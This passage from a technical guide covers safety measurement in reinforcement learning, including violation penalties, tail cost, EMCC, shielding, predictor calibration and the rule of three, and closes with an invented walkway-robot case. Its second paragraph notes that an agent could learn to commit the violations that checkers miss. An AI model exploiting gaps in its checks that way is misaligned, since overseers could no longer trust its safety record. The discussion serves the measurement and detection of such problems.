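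The penalty also helped on other kinds of tasks. In 32 unseen tasks where the rules about evidence changed partway through, the agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained without it and 67.2% for the original model. When these tasks also included changing permissions, the penalty raised the rate only from 45.3% to 56.3%.

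Shen built the tasks so that a permitted solution always exists and a program can detect every violation. Real tasks often have neither property. If a violation gains 0.2 reward and the penalty is 1, a checker that catches violations at random must catch more than 20% of them for violations to reduce reward on average. But real checkers miss some kinds of violation more than others, and an agent could learn to commit those.

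Each comparison used one trained agent per method, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Finding no profitable violations in the table's 48 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, even if the attempts were independent. Shen also leaves open whether larger models would learn violations more or less easily.

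## Checking a training run

A robot can finish training with a safe policy after breaking the limit for most of the run. It can also stay within its risk budget throughout and never learn to cross the walkway. To tell these cases apart, a planner needs a log of every step and several measures computed from it.

For each step, the log should record the state, the reward, the cost, the policy's version number and the hazard predictor's score. It should also record the action the policy proposed and the action the robot took, because they differ wherever the filter intervened. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also marks each step on which the environment changed, which makes it easy to look for violations just after a change.

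Every summary of this log can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | Bad reason for a good value | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The robot gains by taking risks | Violations |
| Total violations | The robot stood still, or the run was short | Steps taken and crossings finished |
| Violations per step | Idle steps after a crossing dilute the rate | Violations per crossing |
| Violations per episode | Episodes were short | Episode length |
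| Coverage | A few episodes supplied most of the visits | Number of separate episodes in each area |
| Predictor accuracy | The predictor rates nearly everything safe | Share of danger states it detects |
| Predictor calibration | The predictor gives every state the average risk | Share it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| Share of actions blocked, if low | The predictor misses danger | Falls with the filter on and off |

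To measure coverage on the walkway, a planner could divide it into 200 cells (40 planks by five strips) and count the cells that at least ten different episodes have visited. Counting steps instead would give too much weight to a robot that stands still.

### Safe at the end, or safe on average

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, measure harm during training as well as at the end:

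cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0)/d

Here C is the expected cost per episode of the policy at that point, and d is the limit. Suppose d = 0.05 on the walkway, and the chance of falling in an episode is 25%, 10%, 4% and 3% in the four quarters of training. The excess is 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0, which averages 0.0625. Dividing by d gives a cumulative violation of 1.25. The final policy is within the limit, but the average excess over the whole run was 125% of the limit.

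On a task where a humanoid robot had to stay below a speed limit, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end. One of them, P3O, had an average overshoot larger than the limit itself. The final results don't show this overshoot, and by those results P3O was the most successful method, with the highest safe reward in 8 of 24 comparisons.

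A single evaluation below the limit is weak evidence that training has reached a safe policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends waiting until the policy has met the target in several consecutive evaluations. A borderline policy that passes half of its evaluations by luck will pass a given five in a row only 3% of the time.

A policy can also meet the limit on average while some episodes far exceed it, like the mix of careful and hurried crossings described earlier. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure this with the tail cost, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. If 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the mean cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, but the tail cost is 100. They tested five standard algorithms in three simulated navigation tasks, and in all nine combinations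 they report, the tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so checking the mean would have caught them. Policies that meet the limit on average but exceed it on tail cost are rarer. In *BCPPO* (2026), they made up 18 of the 175 final policies.

Tetteh and Fleming report one policy with a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost (the mean over the worst tenth of episodes) of 204, a ratio of 10.2. If costs can't be negative, the tail cost can be at most ten times the mean, so the 20 must be rounded. Nearly all of the cost came from one episode in ten.

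If the only cost is a fall that ends the episode, the tail cost adds no information beyond the chance of falling. For example, a 1% chance of falling always gives a tail cost of 0.1. The tail cost is useful for costs that can build up, such as steps spent tilting too far.

### How long violations last

Two episodes with the same total cost can still differ in how long each violation lasts. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps, or EMCC:

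EMCC = E[ max over episodes in a rollout of (longest run of cost steps ÷ episode length) ]

A rollout is the set of episodes the robot collects between two updates of its policy. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the episode's length.
3. Take the highest of these values in each rollout.
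4. Keep only the highest values, for example the top 10% of rollouts.
5. Average them.

Suppose two walkway robots each spend 24 steps of every 200-step episode tilted more than 20 degrees. The first leans over once for all 24 steps, so its EMCC is 24/200 = 0.12. The second leans over eight times for three steps each, so its EMCC is 3/200 = 0.015. The two robots have the same total cost, cost per step and tail cost.

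Eckel and colleagues argue that brief breaches are less harmful and more informative, because they keep the agent near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost, one with eight consecutive cost steps and one with three. They don't test whether data with briefer breaches produces a better critic.

The paper compares five algorithms on seven tasks, with three training runs each. Circle2D is a small task in which the agent approaches a target inside a forbidden circle, and PointCircle is a standard navigation task. Some of the results are below.

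| Task and algorithm | Cost per training step | EMCC by third of training | Final cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Circle2D level 3, TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.0 | 5 |
| PointCircle, TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.7 | 25 |
| PointCircle, SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 | 25 |

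CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step in Circle2D, but WCSAC's violations lasted much longer. WCSAC still ended with the safer policy, so EMCC, which measures how long violations last during training, can't replace a test of the final policy.

CPO and TRPO-Lag learn only from their latest rollout. In 11 of 14 cases, their EMCC was lower in the last third of training than in the first, which suggests that their longest violations come early. The three algorithms that learn from a replay buffer had no clear trend.

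A low EMCC can also mean that the agent has stopped exploring. TRPO-Lag scored well on EMCC in Circle2D because it learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden circle. Nine cost steps in a 50-step episode give an EMCC of only 0.18, but the agent's final cost of 9 was still almost twice the limit.

The comparison between algorithms is flawed because rollout size affects the score. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout, while the other three algorithms collected one. If 5% of episodes contain a long violation, 40% of ten-episode rollouts include at least one. After step 4, every remaining ten-episode rollout has a long violation, compared with half of the single-episode ones, so the same behaviour scores about twice as high with ten-episode rollouts. CPO beat WCSAC despite this disadvantage. The larger rollouts may partly explain TRPO-Lag's high scores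 in PointCircle. A planner should use the same number of episodes per rollout for every method.

### Counting by episode, step and crossing

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake and plotted reward against training steps instead of episodes. Shielded games lasted longer, as in the maze of traps described earlier, so comparing agents by episode would have favoured the shielded ones, with more practice per episode. On the walkway, the robot with a filter gets more than three times as much practice as the robot without one in the same number of episodes.

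For safety, counting by episode has the opposite effect and makes the filter look less useful than it is. These figures come from the earlier 100,000-step example, in which a crossing takes 150 steps:

| | Free exploration | With a filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls per episode | 0.98 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Falls per step | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Falls per completed crossing | 20 | 0.45 | 46 |

All three ratios are correct. Falls per step matter if the team pays for time on the walkway, and falls per crossing matter if it needs crossings.

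The planner should also test the final policy with the filter on and off. Könighofer and colleagues did this with an agent that took risks to cut off its opponent. With a shield on during the test, the agent trained with a shield won 906 games and the agent trained without one won 913. With the shield off, they won 698 and 870. Penalising the first agent in training for each blocked action raised its wins in the unshielded test to 776 at best. A large gap between the two tests means the policy depends on its filter, which is acceptable only if the filter stays on after training.

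### Testing the hazard predictor

A predictor that detects 95% of danger states and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones can still raise mostly false alarms if danger states are rare. If 1% of 10,000 states are danger states, it flags 95 of the 100 danger states and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, a *precision* of about 16%.

Precision also falls as the robot improves, even if the predictor stays the same. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision is 68% when danger states make up 10% of the data and 2% when they make up 0.1%. Someone who watches only precision could conclude that the predictor is getting worse when the robot is falling less often. It is clearer to track the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and report precision separately.

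The planner can check calibration by grouping states by predicted risk and comparing each group's prediction with what happened next. If 1,000 states have a predicted risk of about 20% and 24 of them lead to a fall, the real risk is 2.4%, and the predictor overestimates it about eightfold. The test data must come from the current policy in their natural proportions, without the extra danger states used in training. Several states before the same fall count as one event, so the 24 states could come from five falls.

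The log can only test calibration for actions that the filter allowed. Checking the rest requires a simulator or supervised trials.

### How many clean episodes a claim needs

If a policy has a chance p of a violation in each episode, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

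Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove that there is none. A team needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation to claim a violation rate below 0.1% per episode. Resetting a real walkway that many times would take 100 hours at two minutes per reset.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 4.6/n after n episodes without a violation, so showing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 such episodes. At 95% confidence, one violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

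A test that allows no violations often rejects a good policy, as in the trials of blocked actions. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, has a 78% chance of failing. Before testing begins, the team should therefore plan a longer test and decide how many violations to accept.

The bound applies only under certain conditions:

- The policy must stay fixed. A clean stretch of training mixes many policies, so it can't certify the last one.
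- The episodes must be independent and resemble the ones the robot will face. Repeating one start position 3,000 times tests little else.
- The team must notice every violation. If the fall sensor detects only half of all falls, the bound doubles.
- The policy must face a fresh test. If the team picks the best of 20 saved policies by their test results, the winner may have been lucky.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups, such as those defined by age and sex in drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 episodes had wind, the bound for windy crossings is 2%, twenty times the overall bound.

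Test episodes evaluate only one trained policy, no matter how many are run, so a team has to repeat the training before claiming that one training method is safer than another. Tomilin and colleagues ran each method 20 times with different random seeds and measured the 95% margin of error. The margin was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the scores from three runs were by chance so close that their margin was narrower than the one from 20 runs. Five runs per method is a sensible minimum.

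### From a sign to its cause

| Sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Few violations, but reward stays flat | The filter blocks safe actions, or the robot has learned to do little | Loosen the filter in a simulator and see whether reward rises faster than falls |
| Violations return late in training | The predictor has forgotten early falls, the policy has reached new places, or the environment has changed | Score early falls with old and new versions of the predictor, map the new falls, and rerun an old policy |
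| Good average cost with rare long breaches | The limit covers only the average, or the robot can't recover from some states | Compute tail cost and EMCC, then sort the worst tenth of episodes by place and cause |
| A predictor fails on a new policy | The policy visits unfamiliar states, or danger states have become rarer | Measure detection and calibration separately on fresh episodes |

One way to check for the first sign is to group policies by reward and compare their violation rates within each group, as *Safe-Support Q-Learning* does, so that a policy can't look safe just because it does nothing. A strict filter can also reduce reward directly. In one of the Snake experiments, a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk kept the snake away from apples, which let its opponent win.

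Late violations often come in bursts, which an average over the whole run can hide. Tomashevskiy's *PeakRisk* is the highest violation rate in any window of, say, 1,000 steps. Twenty falls spread evenly over 100,000 steps give a peak of 0.1%, while twenty falls within 1,000 steps give 2%. The definition is more useful than the results published with it, because for two of the four methods tested, the reported average over 1,000-step windows is higher than the reported maximum, which is impossible.

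A stricter limit doesn't always prevent rare long breaches. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on a navigation task with many hazards, reward fell to almost nothing before the tail cost came within the limit. Stricter limits did work on some walking and running tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest checking how often an episode is both safe and successful. Nearly all episodes were both in two of the walking and running tasks, compared with 7% or less in two navigation tasks. This rate is only correlated with whether stricter limits work, but if it is low, the robot probably needs better data or a different route more than a lower limit.

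If a predictor gives wrong probabilities on a new policy but still ranks dangerous states above safe ones, the odds correction may be enough to fix it. If its ranking is poor, it needs data from the new policy.

### A case: the falls come back

In an invented example, a team trains the walkway robot in a simulator for 100,000 steps with a safety critic as its filter. The replay buffer keeps the latest 20,000 steps.

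| Training steps | Falls | Falls per episode | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20,000 | 200 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 20,000–40,000 | 60 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 20 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 60,000–80,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 80,000–100,000 | 50 | 0.39 | 1% |

The last row shows the filter blocking fewer actions. If the policy had become riskier and the critic still worked, the filter would be blocking more, so the team suspects that the critic is faulty.

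The check compares versions of the critic saved at steps 60,000 and 85,000 on danger states from the first 40,000 steps. When both are set to flag 5% of safe states, the older version detects 90% of the danger states and the newer one detects 40%. Most of the new falls happen at the same gap as the early ones, so the policy hasn't moved to an unfamiliar part of the environment. When the policy from step 60,000 is run again with the critic from that step, it falls as often as it did then, so the simulator hasn't changed. The critic has forgotten the early falls, and by step 80,000 the buffer held only ten of them.

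Training for longer would probably repeat the cycle. The team instead goes back to step 60,000 and keeps every fall in the buffer permanently. It fills 10% of each critic batch with danger states and corrects the critic's outputs for their extra share. To check that any improvement comes from this change, the team runs the remaining 40,000 steps five times with the new buffer and five times with the old one. In the last 20,000 steps, the robot falls 0 to 2 times per run with the new buffer and 31 to 58 times with the old one.

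The team then freezes one of the new policies, turns off random exploration and runs 1,000 fresh episodes with the filter on. The robot falls twice, which gives an upper bound of 0.63% on the fall rate. The team had set a maximum of 1% for moving to the real walkway, so the policy passes.

This bound covers only the simulator. The team decides to go ahead with 475 real crossings, with the filter on and the robot in a harness. The resets will take about 16 hours. With one fall, the upper bound would be 1%. If the robot falls a second time, it goes back to the simulator.
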